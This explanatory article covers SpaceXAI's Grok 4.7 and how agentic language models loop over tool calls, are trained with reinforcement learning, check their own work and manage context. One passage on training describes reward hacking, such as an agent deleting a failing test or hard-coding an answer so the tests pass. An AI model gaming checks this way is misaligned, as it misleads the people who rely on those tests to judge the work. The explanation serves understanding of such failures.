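# Grok 4.7: longer autonomous work, tool use and self-evaluation

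## Grok 4.7 and how an AI agent works

Grok 4.7 is a large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. SpaceXAI, the artificial intelligence unit of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, released it on 21 September 2026 for programming and for office work such as research, spreadsheets and presentations. The model can answer questions in a chat, but SpaceXAI built it mainly to work as an agent. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and choosing again until it stops.

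SpaceXAI claims in its launch announcement, *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026), that the model works longer on difficult tasks than the previous version, Grok 4.6, and checks its own work more carefully. Cursor, the coding company that trained the model jointly with SpaceXAI, also claims in its own *Introducing Grok 4.7* that the model uses tools and adjusts its approach over many steps until it reaches a finished result. These claims affect how closely a person still has to supervise the model. An agent that works alone for hours gives its user few chances to check its work, so more depends on whether the model finds its own mistakes.

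### The company and its models

Musk founded the company as xAI in 2023. SpaceX bought it in February 2026, as Gerut (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*. SpaceX listed its own shares on the Nasdaq in June. The AI unit took the name SpaceXAI in July, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). On 4 October Musk posted that he would rename the unit SpaceXSI, following President Trump's push to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026). Some news sites already use the new name.

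Musk turned to Cursor, a startup with a popular AI code editor, after Grok fell behind at programming. Anonymous sources told Bloomberg in April that some SpaceX engineers were slow to adopt Grok because rival tools worked better (*Musk Makes $60 Billion Gamble After xAI Slips Behind in Coding*, 2026). Some of xAI's own employees were writing code with Claude, a model made by its competitor Anthropic.

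Grok models were trained on Cursor's data before Cursor's owners had sold the company. *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (IANS, 2026) quotes a June post in which Musk wrote that Grok 4.5 was built on a model with 1.5 trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), "with Cursor data added in supplemental training". *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (Moon, 2026) describes that version as the first that SpaceXAI trained with Cursor.

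Press accounts disagree about when the purchase happened. SiliconANGLE reports a $60 billion purchase in June, and Axios' *Scoop* on the Grok 4.5 launch in July treats it as complete. But Quartz (2026) reported that same month that the parties still expected the all-stock deal to close in the third quarter, and AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026) dates the acquisition to August. Most likely, the companies agreed to the deal by June and closed it in August. If so, Grok 4.5 was a joint project between two separate companies, and SpaceX owned both sides of the partnership by the time of Grok 4.7.

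Grok 4.5 came out on 8 July 2026, Grok 4.6 on 12 August and Grok 4.7 on 21 September. This roughly matched Musk's promise in June to release a new model "completely trained from scratch" every month for the rest of the year. The pace slowed with Grok 4.8, a model of 2.5 trillion parameters. In mid-September Musk expected it to finish its first phase of training within the week, but he did not report that it had moved on to the next phase until 10 November. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026) relays one of the reasons given for the delay, a rewrite of the company's training software.

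Grok 4.7 was still SpaceXAI's latest released model in the first week of December. On 29 November, Big Hat Group's *xAI Weekly* (2026) listed Grok 4.8 as in beta testing, with no public price or release date. A rumour of a launch on 9 December is based on a teaser image with a faint "9" in one corner. Schock's *Grok 4.8* (2026) found no confirmation from the company.

### Where people use it

Three products matter for what follows.

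- **Cursor** is a code editor in which a programmer can hand a task to an agent and review the changes it makes.
- **Grok Build** is SpaceXAI's own coding agent for the terminal, the text window in which programmers type commands.
- **Grok Bot** is an assistant for general office work, such as drafting email. SpaceXAI launched it on 11 August, going by Hall (2026), in *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6*.

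The names have since shifted. At the end of November SpaceX renamed Cursor as Grok Build, so that the editor and the terminal tool now share one brand. Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, noted that the editor kept its agent harness, meaning the software around the model that runs its tool calls, returns the results and manages what it can see. According to AlternativeTo, the same harness now runs the terminal tool too. Anyone who reads about Grok 4.7 in material from September should therefore take "Cursor" as the editor and "Grok Build" as the terminal tool. (To add to the muddle, SpaceXAI also had a model called grok-build-0.1, which it withdrew from its developer service on 19 November.)

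Developers can also use Grok 4.7 through other companies' coding harnesses and cloud platforms, or through SpaceXAI's API, which lets their own programs send text to the model and get text back. API customers pay by the token, the unit of text that models read and write, which is often part of a word. List prices start at $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, the same as for Grok 4.6. A variant with twice the output speed costs twice as much.

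### The agent loop

A language model only produces text, so it cannot open a file or run a program itself. When its output contains a tool call, which is a request in an agreed format such as "run this command", the harness carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model receives next. Because the model and the harness are separate, the renamed Grok Build can also run models from Anthropic and Google.

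Suppose a programmer's shop website has a function that turns written prices into numbers. One of its tests, a small program that compares the function's answer with the right one, is failing. The programmer asks for a fix, and the harness passes the request to the model along with standing instructions and a list of available tools. The work might then go as follows.

1. The model calls for a run of the tests. The harness runs them and returns the output: for the price "1,200" the test expected 1200, and the function gave 1.2.
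2. The model asks for the file that contains the function. The code turns every comma into a decimal point.
3. The model calls for an edit, so that the function deletes commas instead. The harness saves the new version.
4. The model calls for the tests again. The original failure is gone, but a test that used to pass now fails. It uses "12,50", a price in the continental European style, and the function gives 1250 where it should give 12.5.
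5. The model revises the edit. The function now deletes a comma only if three digits follow it, and otherwise turns it into a decimal point.
6. The model calls for the tests once more, and they all pass.

The model then writes a short summary of the change. Because this message contains no tool call, the harness treats the task as finished and returns control to the programmer.

Each number in the list marks one step, which is one turn of the loop and usually consists of one tool call and its result. A task with six steps is very short. Cursor reports that Grok 4.7, at its extra high setting, took 110 steps per task on CursorBench 4.1, a set of coding tasks that Cursor uses to test models.

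An agent can check its own work both during a task and at the end. In the example, the model did a progress check between steps 4 and 5, judging whether its work so far was right and its plan still good, and it changed the plan as a result. It skipped the final review, in which an agent inspects the finished result before handing it over. That review could have caught a remaining bug. The function still fails on a price such as "1.200,50", a format also common in continental Europe, because the code turns it into "1.200.50", which is not a number. All the tests pass because none of them covers that case.

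The tests themselves are an external check, meaning that their result comes from outside the model. A compiler, which translates code for the machine and rejects what it cannot translate, can serve the same purpose, and so can a source document against which someone compares a figure. A check by another agent may not be external. Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, explains that the Grok Bot harness can split a job among several agents, which work in parallel and verify each other's output. If Grok 4.7 drives all of those agents, their checks still come from the same model. These checks may well be useful, since a fresh look can turn up errors, but the agents will probably share any mistaken belief that the model holds in general.

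The model has no running memory of the task, so at each step it uses the text that the harness supplies, which normally includes the request, the earlier tool calls and their results. This text has to fit in the context window, which is the maximum number of tokens the model can take into account at once. Cursor offers Grok 4.7 with a standard window of 256,000 tokens and a long one of 500,000. Six steps on a pricing function fit easily in either window, but a hundred steps through a large codebase may not, because every opened file and every page of test output adds to the total. The harness then has to leave something out or replace it with a summary, and the agent may lose track of a requirement that the model read correctly at the start.

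Users can also set the reasoning effort, which controls how much a model thinks, by writing intermediate text, before and between actions. This text takes time and costs money, as other output does. At a higher setting, the model in the example might have worked through the European prices before step 3 and avoided an edit. A model can look more careful than its predecessor just because it ran at a higher setting, which complicates comparisons between versions. Most of the scores SpaceXAI published for Grok 4.7 come from the xhigh setting, compared with high for Grok 4.6.

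### What training contributes

A harness can instruct a model to rerun the tests after an edit. Whether the model does so reliably, and what it does when they fail, depends largely on its training, which has several phases.

The first and largest training phase produces the base model, which has learned to continue text of all kinds but has not yet been trained to act as an assistant or agent. Companies often build several releases on one base model, as Deutscher points out, but Grok 4.7 has a new one that is larger than Grok 4.6's. Supervised fine-tuning may come next. According to SiliconANGLE, SpaceXAI did this for Grok 4.6 by refining the model on sample prompts with ready-made answers. The next phase is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a training program adjusts it towards the attempts that score well.

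For the failing test, reinforcement learning might let the model try the repair many times and give one point to each attempt that ends with all the tests passing. The training program then changes the model's parameters to make the choices in the successful attempts more likely. If attempts that include rerunning the tests succeed more often, the model becomes more likely to rerun them, without anyone having to specify that it should.

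Training also reinforces bad habits if they earn points. An agent could delete the failing test, or add a line that returns 1200 whenever the input is exactly "1,200". Either way, the tests pass and the attempt earns its point. Satisfying the measure of success without doing the task it was meant to measure is called reward hacking.

Scoring can also go wrong without any cheating, and this may have delayed Grok 4.7. Musk had first announced the model for 12 September. Two days later, the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *马斯克：Grok 4.8模型本周完成训练，参数量2.5万亿* (2026), gave a possible reason for the delay: the reinforcement learning had penalised long responses too heavily, so the model gave up on hard tasks too early and did not check its work rigorously.

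Suppose, for illustration, that a success earns 1 point and every thousand tokens of output carries a penalty of 0.02 points. A hard task that takes 60,000 tokens and succeeds half the time then earns 0.5 points on average and loses 1.2, for a net loss of 0.7. Giving up after a thousand tokens loses only 0.02, so training favours giving up. Training will also tend to remove a final review that takes 5,000 tokens and raises the chance of success from 80% to 85%, because the review gains 0.05 points on average and loses 0.1. A smaller penalty would reverse both results. At 0.005 points per thousand tokens, the hard task nets 0.2 points on average and the review gains twice what it loses.

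A week after that report SpaceXAI released the model and advertised the opposite of both faults.

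## What SpaceXAI disclosed and how it differs from its account of Grok 4.6

SpaceXAI's main claim, near the top of the launch announcement, is that Grok 4.7 "works longer on difficult tasks, checks its own work more carefully" and has the company's best-calibrated safeguards so far. In a later paragraph on training, SpaceXAI adds that the model is better at managing longer context, which presumably means it performs better when a task has accumulated a lot of text. SpaceXAI defines none of these terms. "Working longer" could mean more hours, more steps or more tokens, and a model could easily use more of one and less of another.

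SpaceXAI does not mention tools in the announcement. The description of tool use comes from Cursor, whose launch page describes a model that "uses tools, checks its own work, adjusts its approach" and keeps moving towards a finished result. Cursor also says that when programming, the model researches unfamiliar systems, edits several files, runs tests and verifies the result. The mention of tests is the most informative part, because a test is an external check, while "verifies" on its own could mean anything from running the finished program to rereading it.

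Neither company writes on its launch page that Grok 4.7 evaluates its progress or reviews its output before delivery, though both would be reasonable paraphrases of the published wording. "Adjusts its approach" implies some kind of progress check. "Verifies the result" comes closest to describing a final review, but Cursor does not say whether the model does this every time or what happens when it finds a fault.

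Companies that resell or host the model add little. In *Grok 4.7 is now available in GitHub Copilot*, GitHub (2026) recommends the model to users of its coding assistant for "agentic coding and complex, multistep workflows" but does not mention self-checking. *Technical Specifications of Grok 4.7*, the reseller CometAPI's summary of SpaceXAI's developer documentation, repeats the advice that developers use context compaction in long agent loops. Compaction replaces older text with something shorter, such as a summary. So SpaceXAI still expects developers to manage some of the context themselves, even if the model has become better at it.

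Press coverage can also make SpaceXAI's claims sound broader than they are. Deutscher mentions agents that verify each other's output, but SpaceXAI announced only that it had trained Grok 4.7 to understand the Grok Bot harness and that this made the model better at conversation and general office work.

### The August account of Grok 4.6

Most of this was familiar from *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026), in which SpaceXAI had announced, less than six weeks earlier, a focus on long-running agents and a model that "stays with complex tasks across many steps". Cursor's sentence about Grok 4.7 is the same except that "difficult" replaces "complex".

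SpaceXAI had also reported self-checking in Grok 4.6. It said in August that on longer trajectories, meaning the full sequence of actions in an agent's run, the model had begun to test its results more often and to check each piece of work before it went on to the next. This is the clearest description of a progress check in either launch.

SpaceXAI went further in its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026). A model card is a developer's report on how it tested a model and what it found. SpaceXAI claims in the card that Grok 4.6 can complete longer and harder tasks on its own than any of its predecessors, and that it needs fewer steps and output tokens than other frontier models.

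| Behaviour | Grok 4.6, August | Grok 4.7, September | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long tasks | Stays with complex tasks across many steps | Works longer on difficult tasks | Degree |
| Self-checking | More self-testing and verification on long runs | Checks its work more carefully than Grok 4.6 | Degree |
| Changing course | Refines a result over several rounds of feedback | Adjusts its approach | Mostly wording |
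| Tool use | Implied by work across a codebase | Stated outright | Wording |
| Long context | No claim | Manages longer context better | New claim |
| Grok Bot | No claim | Trained to understand its harness | New claim |
| Economy | Fewer steps and tokens than other frontier models | No claim | Dropped |

SpaceXAI and Cursor may mean different things when they describe the model changing course. In August SpaceXAI wrote of several rounds of *feedback*, which suggests a person commenting on each draft. Cursor now writes of several rounds of *refinement*, which the model could carry out alone. The difference would matter a good deal for supervision, but one changed word is weak evidence for it, and the change may be only stylistic.

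AWS's listing for the older model, *Grok 4.6*, already gives a context window of 500,000 tokens, the same as the long window that Cursor offers for Grok 4.7. The claim about context therefore does not reflect a larger maximum window. If there is an improvement, it is in how well the model uses the text it receives.

Dropping the claim of economy makes sense, since a company can hardly advertise a model both for working longer and for taking fewer steps. The Standard's *SpaceXAI to launch Grok 47 model in 10 days to outpace rivals* reports that Musk predicted before the launch that Grok 4.7 would use tokens more efficiently than Grok 4.6 but run slightly slower. At launch, SpaceXAI said it served both models at the same speed, but it made no general claim about token efficiency.

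*Grok 4.6 is now available in GitHub Copilot* (GitHub, 2026) reports that in GitHub's own tests, Grok 4.6 did especially well on longer tasks that need sustained reasoning and tool use. GitHub's notice for Grok 4.7 contains no test results.

### Behaviours, training choices and scores

The statements about working longer, checking more carefully, using tools and changing course all describe behaviour. In August SpaceXAI explained roughly how it arrived at such a description of Grok 4.6. It had tried the model on projects meant to stretch it, and noticed the extra self-testing on the longer runs. Neither company describes a comparable trial for Grok 4.7. Someone presumably compared the two models before writing "more carefully", but an outsider cannot tell what tasks and reasoning effort they used, or whether anyone measured the difference.

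The statements about training are more concrete. Besides using a larger base model, SpaceXAI and Cursor gave Grok 4.7 a longer run of reinforcement learning, weighted towards problems that take many hours. The new base model is the clearest change from Grok 4.6. SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), a disclosure for the European Union market, lists Grok 4.6 as a fine-tuning of Grok 4.5, so that upgrade built on an existing model. According to The Standard, Musk put the new model at 2.1 trillion parameters, compared with about 1.5 trillion for Grok 4.5 and 4.6. These choices show that the companies were aiming for longer work, but not that they achieved it. Because the base model and the later training changed together, nobody outside the companies can tell which of them produced any improvement in self-checking.

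Grok 4.7 beats Grok 4.6 on all seven benchmarks in the launch table, mostly at a higher reasoning effort. CometAPI's *Grok 4.7 の技術仕様*, a specification sheet in Japanese, gives the lower setting, high, as the default for developers. All seven scores rate what the model produced, so a higher score could come from catching more mistakes or from making fewer.

Even the labels that refer to time are hard to interpret. SpaceXAI's launch table lists the AA Briefcase benchmark under "multi-hour office work", but the Grok 4.6 card described the version used then as a set of "multi-week" professional projects. One label may refer to the agent's time and the other to a human professional's, but SpaceXAI does not say. Readers cannot tell from either label how long Grok 4.7 worked.

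### The model cards

SpaceXAI has a history of late safety documents. In *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, Nolan (2025) described how the company launched Grok 4 without a system card (also called a model card), although such reports were standard in the industry. By April 2026 the company had changed its practice and published the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (xAI, 2026), which covers misuse, loss of control and dangerous capabilities.

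The criticism returned with Grok 4.5, when Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*, complained that the model had arrived without any safety documentation. That was true at the time, but SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* is dated 14 July, six days after the launch that Axios reported. The version revised on 20 July lists FalseClaimBench, a test that, judging by its name, probably measures how often a model makes false claims. That could be relevant to an agent that reports its own work as finished and correct. The Grok 4.6 card does not list the test.

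Park's outlet made the same complaint in August. Forkast's *Grok 4.6 Matches GPT-5.6 Sol on Composite Intelligence* (2026) calls Grok 4.6 the second release in a row without a model card, and a risk for anyone who builds autonomous agents on it. (Forkast calls its writers "minds", which may mean that they are AI personas.) The complaint is doubtful in this case, because the Grok 4.6 card bears the launch date, 12 August. Forkast may have missed the card, which SpaceXAI did not mention in its announcement, or SpaceXAI may have posted it later and backdated it. SpaceXAI had finished a version by 17 August, when it issued a revision that corrected results on four tests, including one of honesty.

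Forkast also complained that SpaceXAI advertised more self-testing on long runs but gave no detailed data on safeguards or on how the model fails. The card does include safeguard results on hacking, biology, attempts to bypass the model's refusals and several other risks, but it has little on how the model fails. SpaceXAI states that the card's main purpose is to detail what the model can do. The two tests under the heading "Behaviors" measure whether the model lies under pressure and whether it abandons a correct answer when a user confidently asserts a wrong one, but neither measures whether an agent notices its own mistakes.

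The card's best evidence on long autonomous work is a single anecdote. SpaceXAI asked a version of Grok 4.6 saved partway through development to speed up the software that runs the model in chat. The agent could experiment freely but had to verify any gain in the full system before proposing a change. In five hours it worked through 297 candidate changes and rejected those with no measurable benefit, including several that had passed small-scale tests. Three of the seven changes it proposed are now in use, and together they make the system process input 3.1% faster and generate output 1.5% faster.

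The checks were useful here because the small-scale tests alone would have let bad changes through. But the agent checked because its instructions required it to, and it relied on an external measurement, so the run provides little evidence of how carefully the model checks without being asked. SpaceXAI also chose the example and does not explain what happened to the other four proposals.

Grok 4.7 also has a model card, which SpaceXAI's announcement does not mention. Cursor's launch page calls it the "official model card" and describes its contents in one sentence, as capability benchmarks and safeguard evaluations. That description also fits the Grok 4.6 card, and nothing in it suggests that SpaceXAI added a measure of self-checking.

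### What the companies left out

The launch pages for Grok 4.7 omit most of what a user would need in order to decide how long to leave the model alone, and the Grok 4.6 card does not supply it for the older model either. The missing figures include:

- how long the model typically works before it finishes, fails or stops to ask. Cursor's average of 110 steps per task is a count for one benchmark, with no duration attached.
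- how often it gives up on a task that it could have completed, which was reportedly one of the faults behind the delay to the release.
- how often it checks its work, and how many of those checks consist of running something as opposed to rereading it.
- what share of its own errors the checks catch, and how often a check leads it to spoil work that was right.
- how often it declares a task finished when it is not.
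- how much of the checking happens only because the harness asks for it.

Without figures on how often the model checks its work and what share of errors the checks catch, "more carefully" could be accurate without the model catching more of its errors. For example, if errors are spread evenly across tasks, a model that checks half of its tasks and catches 60% of the errors in them catches 30% of all its errors. A successor that checks every task but catches only 30% of the errors does no better, even though it checks twice as often.

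SpaceXAI could measure at least part of this. In InferenceEval, one of the internal tests in the Grok 4.6 card, agents change the software that runs SpaceXAI's own models. SpaceXAI kept the agents from verifying their results because it considered this a fairer measure of ability. Grok 4.6 scored 46.9%, and SpaceXAI published no score with verification allowed. Running the same tasks that way would show how much being able to check improves the results.

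## Working longer on one task

When SpaceXAI claims that Grok 4.7 works longer, it could be referring to any of five quantities:

- human time, which is how long a skilled person would need for the task, whatever model does the work
- running time, which is how long the agent takes from the request to its last message, including any waiting
- steps, which are the turns of the agent's loop
- tokens, usually meaning the text the model writes during the run, though some counts include the text it reads
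- context span, which is how much text the agent has to keep straight at once to get the task right, such as requirements, code and earlier findings.

The table shows how far these measures can diverge, with invented figures for three jobs on the shop website from the earlier example.

| Job | Human time | Running time | Steps | Tokens written | Context span |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run a slow set of tests and report the result | 5 minutes, plus waiting | 6 hours | 3 | 500 | 2,000 tokens |
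| Rename a function in 200 files, one file at a time | 2 minutes | 1 hour | 400 | 60,000 | 500 tokens |
| Find out why the shop charges a few customers twice | 2 days | 30 minutes | 40 | 30,000 | 150,000 tokens |

The tests take six hours only because they run slowly. The renaming takes 400 steps because the agent opens and edits each file separately, whereas a programmer would use the editor's rename command. The billing fault is by far the hardest job, yet it has the shortest running time. It is hard because of its context span, since the agent has to compare the payment code, the order code and the logs.

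Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), on the company's own coding model, describes a real task much like the billing fault. A user complains that an operation reports failure after three attempts, although the second and third succeeded. The agent has to read the code alongside the server logs, which also contain unrelated warnings. The cause is a bug in a build tool, a program that converts code into another form before it runs. The converted code keeps the error from an earlier attempt and raises it again at the end. The complaint is only a few lines long, as is typical of Cursor's test tasks. Their median request is 390 characters long, and the median solution changes 181 lines of code.

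Slow or wasteful work also counts as long on some of these measures. An agent that reads the same file four times, or spends an hour on a wrong idea, adds running time, steps and tokens without getting closer to a result. In an experiment in *From Memory to Guide* (2026), coding agents worked on 13 demanding tasks, with and without an added memory system, for more than 4.3 hours per run on average. The memory system is called Composer but appears to be unrelated to Cursor's model. On four tasks that took eight and a half hours on average, it raised the pass rate from 29.9% to 37.1%, and the main agent used 32% fewer tokens. The overall saving may be smaller, because the count leaves out any tokens that the memory system itself used.

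SpaceXAI trained Grok 4.7 on "problems that take many hours to complete" but does not say whether a person or the agent needs those hours. The company was clearer in its August card for Grok 4.6, which it tested on SWE-Marathon, a set of very long programming tasks. It wrote that these tasks can require runs of several hours and millions of tokens, so it meant the agent's time. SpaceXAI left SWE-Marathon out of the launch table for Grok 4.7, although it is one of the most direct tests of the claim that the model can work for longer.

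Cursor reports that Grok 4.7 averaged 110 steps, 90,268 tokens and $10.19 per task on CursorBench 4.1. The token figure probably covers only what the model wrote, because 90,268 tokens would cost 54 cents even at the output price of $6 per million. At the input price of $2 per million, the remaining $9.65 would pay for about 4.8 million tokens of reading, or 44,000 per step. The model reads so much because the harness resends the accumulated text at every step. If SpaceXAI discounts text its servers have already processed, as many providers do, the model read even more than this.

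Grok 4.6 averaged 41,136 output tokens at the same reasoning effort, less than half as many as Grok 4.7, but on CursorBench 3.2, an older version with different tasks. SpaceXAI says that version 4.0 stresses longer-running work, so the newer tasks could account for the whole increase.

### Why long tasks are hard

Small error rates add up over many steps. Suppose each step has a 99% chance of being right, the steps are independent, and a single mistake ruins the task. The chance of completing 110 steps is then 0.99¹¹⁰, or about 33%. At 98% per step it falls to 11%, and at 99.9% it rises to 90%. An agent that makes a tenth as many errors can complete ten times as many steps with about the same chance of success, so a small improvement per step can make much longer tasks feasible.

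Real runs do not follow this formula closely, partly because steps differ in difficulty. Suppose that 100 of the 110 steps are routine, such as opening a file, and succeed 99.99% of the time, while the other ten are decisions that succeed 90% of the time. The chance that the whole run succeeds is about 35%, almost the same as before. Raising the reliability of those ten decisions to 97% increases it to 73%, while perfecting the routine steps would add almost nothing.

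Reliability per step also varies between tasks. Suppose the model is 99.9% reliable per step on half of its tasks, perhaps those in a familiar programming language, and 98.1% reliable on the rest. Its average reliability per step is still 99%, but it completes 51% of the tasks, compared with 33% if it were 99% reliable per step on every task. An average over many tasks is therefore a poor predictor of the chance of success on a particular one.

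The formula also leaves out the agent's ability to recover from mistakes. In the example of the failing test, the model's first edit was wrong, but the model still fixed the test. An agent that can undo its mistakes does not need 110 perfect steps in a row. A later section covers how much checking for mistakes helps.

An early mistake can also be hard to recover from, because a language model continues the text it has received, and in a long run much of that text is its own output. If the model wrongly writes at step 10 that a billing fault is in the payment code, that claim stays in the context, and the model may spend dozens of steps repairing code that already worked. Each repair can be competent, so nothing looks wrong until someone questions the original diagnosis.

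*H1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models do well on short reasoning problems but get worse as the chain of reasoning grows. Earlier mistakes may be misleading the model, but independent errors would also produce a decline. A cleaner test would give a model the same step after two versions of the history, one correct and one with planted mistakes. If the step does not depend on the mistakes and the model still does worse after the flawed history, the mistakes are misleading it.

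### From Grok 4.6's training to Grok 4.7's

SpaceXAI has published more about how it trained Grok 4.6 than about how it trained Grok 4.7. The Grok 4.6 card describes four training phases.

1. The first phase, pretraining, used public data, data that SpaceXAI generated itself and data that it had secured the rights to use. The cutoff was January 2026.
2. Supplemental training added selected material on reasoning, advanced technical concepts and engineering, along with anonymised records of work in Cursor. It ran longer than for Grok 4.5.
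3. For supervised fine-tuning, Grok 4.5 produced sample runs at different reasoning efforts and in different harnesses. Automated checks by AI models removed the faulty ones.
4. Reinforcement learning covered office work, general coding, web development, computer-aided design and kernel optimisation, which means speeding up the small programs that do the calculations on AI chips.

Because the sample runs came from Grok 4.5, Grok 4.6 probably began with similar habits, including when it treated a task as finished. If so, any greater persistence would have come mostly from the reinforcement learning. SpaceXAI noticed the extra self-testing on long runs in the finished model but did not trace it to a particular training phase.

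SpaceXAI and Cursor said they used a larger base model for Grok 4.7, ran reinforcement learning for longer and gave more weight to long problems. They did not say whether they repeated the supplemental training or the fine-tuning on sample runs.

The often-repeated size of the new base model comes from a post that Musk wrote in July, almost two months before the release. Mullick (2026), in *Elon Musk says Grok 4.6 is weeks away*, quotes and links to the post: "Grok 4.7 will be the 2.1T model released a few weeks later." In the same post, Musk put Grok 4.6 at 1.5 trillion parameters, which SpaceXAI confirmed by describing it as part of a "1.5T-scale model family". The launch announcement for Grok 4.7 calls the base model larger but gives no number, so the figure of 2.1 trillion, an increase of 40%, is only what Musk said was planned. It is probably right, although in the same post he wrongly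 predicted that the model would run slightly slower.

A larger base model can help on long tasks by getting more of the individual steps right. Parameter counts are at best a rough guide to this, partly because many models use only some of their parameters for each token. Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion per token. SpaceXAI has not published how many parameters either Grok model uses per token.

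Cursor has some evidence that a better base model leads to better results from reinforcement learning. Its researchers took a smaller model, gave three copies different amounts of extra training on code, and put all three through the same reinforcement learning. The copies that had become better at predicting code also scored higher afterward. The experiment varied the amount of training, not the model's size, so it only indirectly supports using a larger base model.

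A longer run of reinforcement learning means more attempts and adjustments, but these could all be on short tasks. Deutscher writes that Grok 4.7 also worked on its training tasks for longer, which fits the weighting towards problems that take many hours. SpaceXAI does not say how strongly it weighted these problems or how it measured the weighting. If one attempt in ten is at a long task and uses twenty times as many tokens as a short attempt, long tasks make up 10% of attempts but 69% of tokens.

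SpaceXAI also does not say where it found enough long problems. One possible source is its parent company's work. *‘It will inherit your thoughts’* (Hong, 2026) reported that Musk told SpaceX employees in the summer that they would be Grok's "parents" as the AI trains on company data, but it is unclear whether this applied to Grok 4.7. Developers can also do without long problems to some extent. Motwani and colleagues propose a way to teach longer reasoning using only existing short problems.

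### Learning from attempts that take hours

Cursor's papers on Composer 2 explain how such training can work. Cursor helped train Grok 4.7 and may well have used similar methods, but neither company has confirmed that any of the methods below were used for Grok 4.7.

In a typical round, the model makes several attempts at one task, and the training program subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score. The program then makes the choices in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. If one attempt in eight succeeds and earns 1 point while the rest earn 0, the average is 0.125, so the success counts for +0.875 and each failure for −0.125.

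When all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. This happens often on hard tasks. If the model succeeds 5% of the time, about two groups in three contain no success (0.95⁸ is 66%). If each attempt takes four hours, such a group wastes 32 hours of agent time. A developer therefore needs long tasks that the model can already complete occasionally. Partial credit would help, but it also gives the model more ways to earn points without solving the problem.

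Long attempts also create a timing problem. If the training program waits for the slowest attempt, expensive chips sit idle. If it updates the model before every attempt has finished, the attempts still running come from an outdated version and may not be suitable for training the new one. Cursor updates the model without waiting, and it reduces the mismatch by loading the new version into attempts already running. One version of Composer may therefore begin a task and another finish it.

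The hardest problem may be working out which steps led to the score. Cursor applies the final score to everything the model wrote during the attempt, so in the failing-test example, the wrong first edit would get as much credit as the correction that followed. In a failed attempt, a hundred good steps can lose credit because of one bad one. These errors tend to cancel out over many attempts, because good steps appear more often in successes than in failures. But longer tasks require more attempts for this to happen, and each attempt is more expensive to run. Scoring every step separately would give a clearer signal, but Motwani and colleagues say this is costly and hard to scale.

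Cursor adds smaller rewards and penalties for particular behaviors. One penalty applies when the model leaves items unfinished on a to-do list it wrote, a fault that matters more as the list gets longer.

Towards the end of training, Cursor also selects harder tasks more often. It judges difficulty by simple signs, such as how many turns the model took and how much it wrote while thinking. These are easy to measure, but as with any measure based on steps or tokens, a task will also look hard if the model merely repeated itself without making progress.

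The penalty for length needs particular care. An earlier section showed how a fixed charge per token can teach a model to give up, which was reportedly one of the faults behind Grok 4.7's delay. Cursor's published method charges less for each additional unit of effort as an attempt goes on:

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

The effort x is a weighted sum of tokens, tool calls and turns, and k and q determine how quickly the curve flattens. Cursor does not give the values it uses for k and q. If k = 1 and q = 0.5, for example, the penalty is 4 for 8 units of effort and only 16 for 80 units.

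The curve changes the result of the earlier example, in which a hard task took 60,000 tokens, succeeded half the time and lost 1.2 points to the penalty. If the penalty is 0.02 times C, with x in thousands of tokens, the model loses only 0.27 points and scores 0.23 on average. A 5,000-token review at the end of that task adds about 0.01 points to the penalty, so it is worthwhile even if it raises the chance of success by only a few percentage points.

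Cursor published this formula in March, six months before the reports of the delay. If those reports were right, SpaceXAI may have penalised length in some other way, or used a similar curve and made it too steep.

Many training programs divide the scores in each group of attempts by their spread, so that all groups carry similar weight. Cursor reports that it leaves out this step because it can magnify small differences. Suppose all eight attempts in a group succeed, but four lose 0.01 points for length. After the division, the gap between the longer and shorter attempts would be as large as the gap between success and failure in a group where half fail, so training would push the model toward brevity as strongly as toward correctness.

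Researchers disagree about what reinforcement learning adds to a model. Some argue that it mainly makes the model more consistent at choosing solutions it could already find occasionally. If so, the average result should improve, but the best of many attempts should hardly change. Cursor found that both improved in Composer 2, which suggests that the model also learned to solve problems it could not solve before. Greater consistency alone would be valuable for long tasks, because a run of 110 steps depends heavily on it.

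### Keeping track of a long task

Grok 4.7 has a standard context window of 256,000 tokens and a long one of 500,000. The long window is about the same size as Grok 4.6's maximum, which Google Cloud lists more precisely as 524,288 tokens.

How many steps fit in a context window depends mostly on the size of the tool results. In Cursor's tests, Grok 4.7 wrote about 820 tokens per step. If each tool result added another 2,000, the standard window would fill after about 90 steps and the long one after about 177.

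Using the whole window is also expensive. At $2 per million tokens, the input for a single step costs about 51 cents with a full standard window and a dollar with a full long window, before any discount for text the servers have already processed. Developers may therefore want to shorten the text even when it fits.

Dropping the oldest text from the context takes no extra computation, but that text usually includes the user's request, so the harness has to keep the request. The agent may have no sign that anything is missing, whether the harness drops text or summarizes it.

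Cursor trained Composer to write better summaries. Cassano and Rush, in *Training Composer for longer horizons*, which Cursor published on 17 March 2026, describe the procedure:

1. The model works until the text reaches a fixed length.
2. The harness inserts a request for a summary.
3. The model thinks about what to keep and writes the summary.
4. It continues from the summary and a short record of the plan, the remaining tasks and the number of earlier summaries.

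The same thing happens during training, where the final score also applies to the summaries. A summary that leaves out something important tends to lead to failure, and the model becomes less likely to write one like it. Summarizing also lets the model learn from attempts much longer than its context window.

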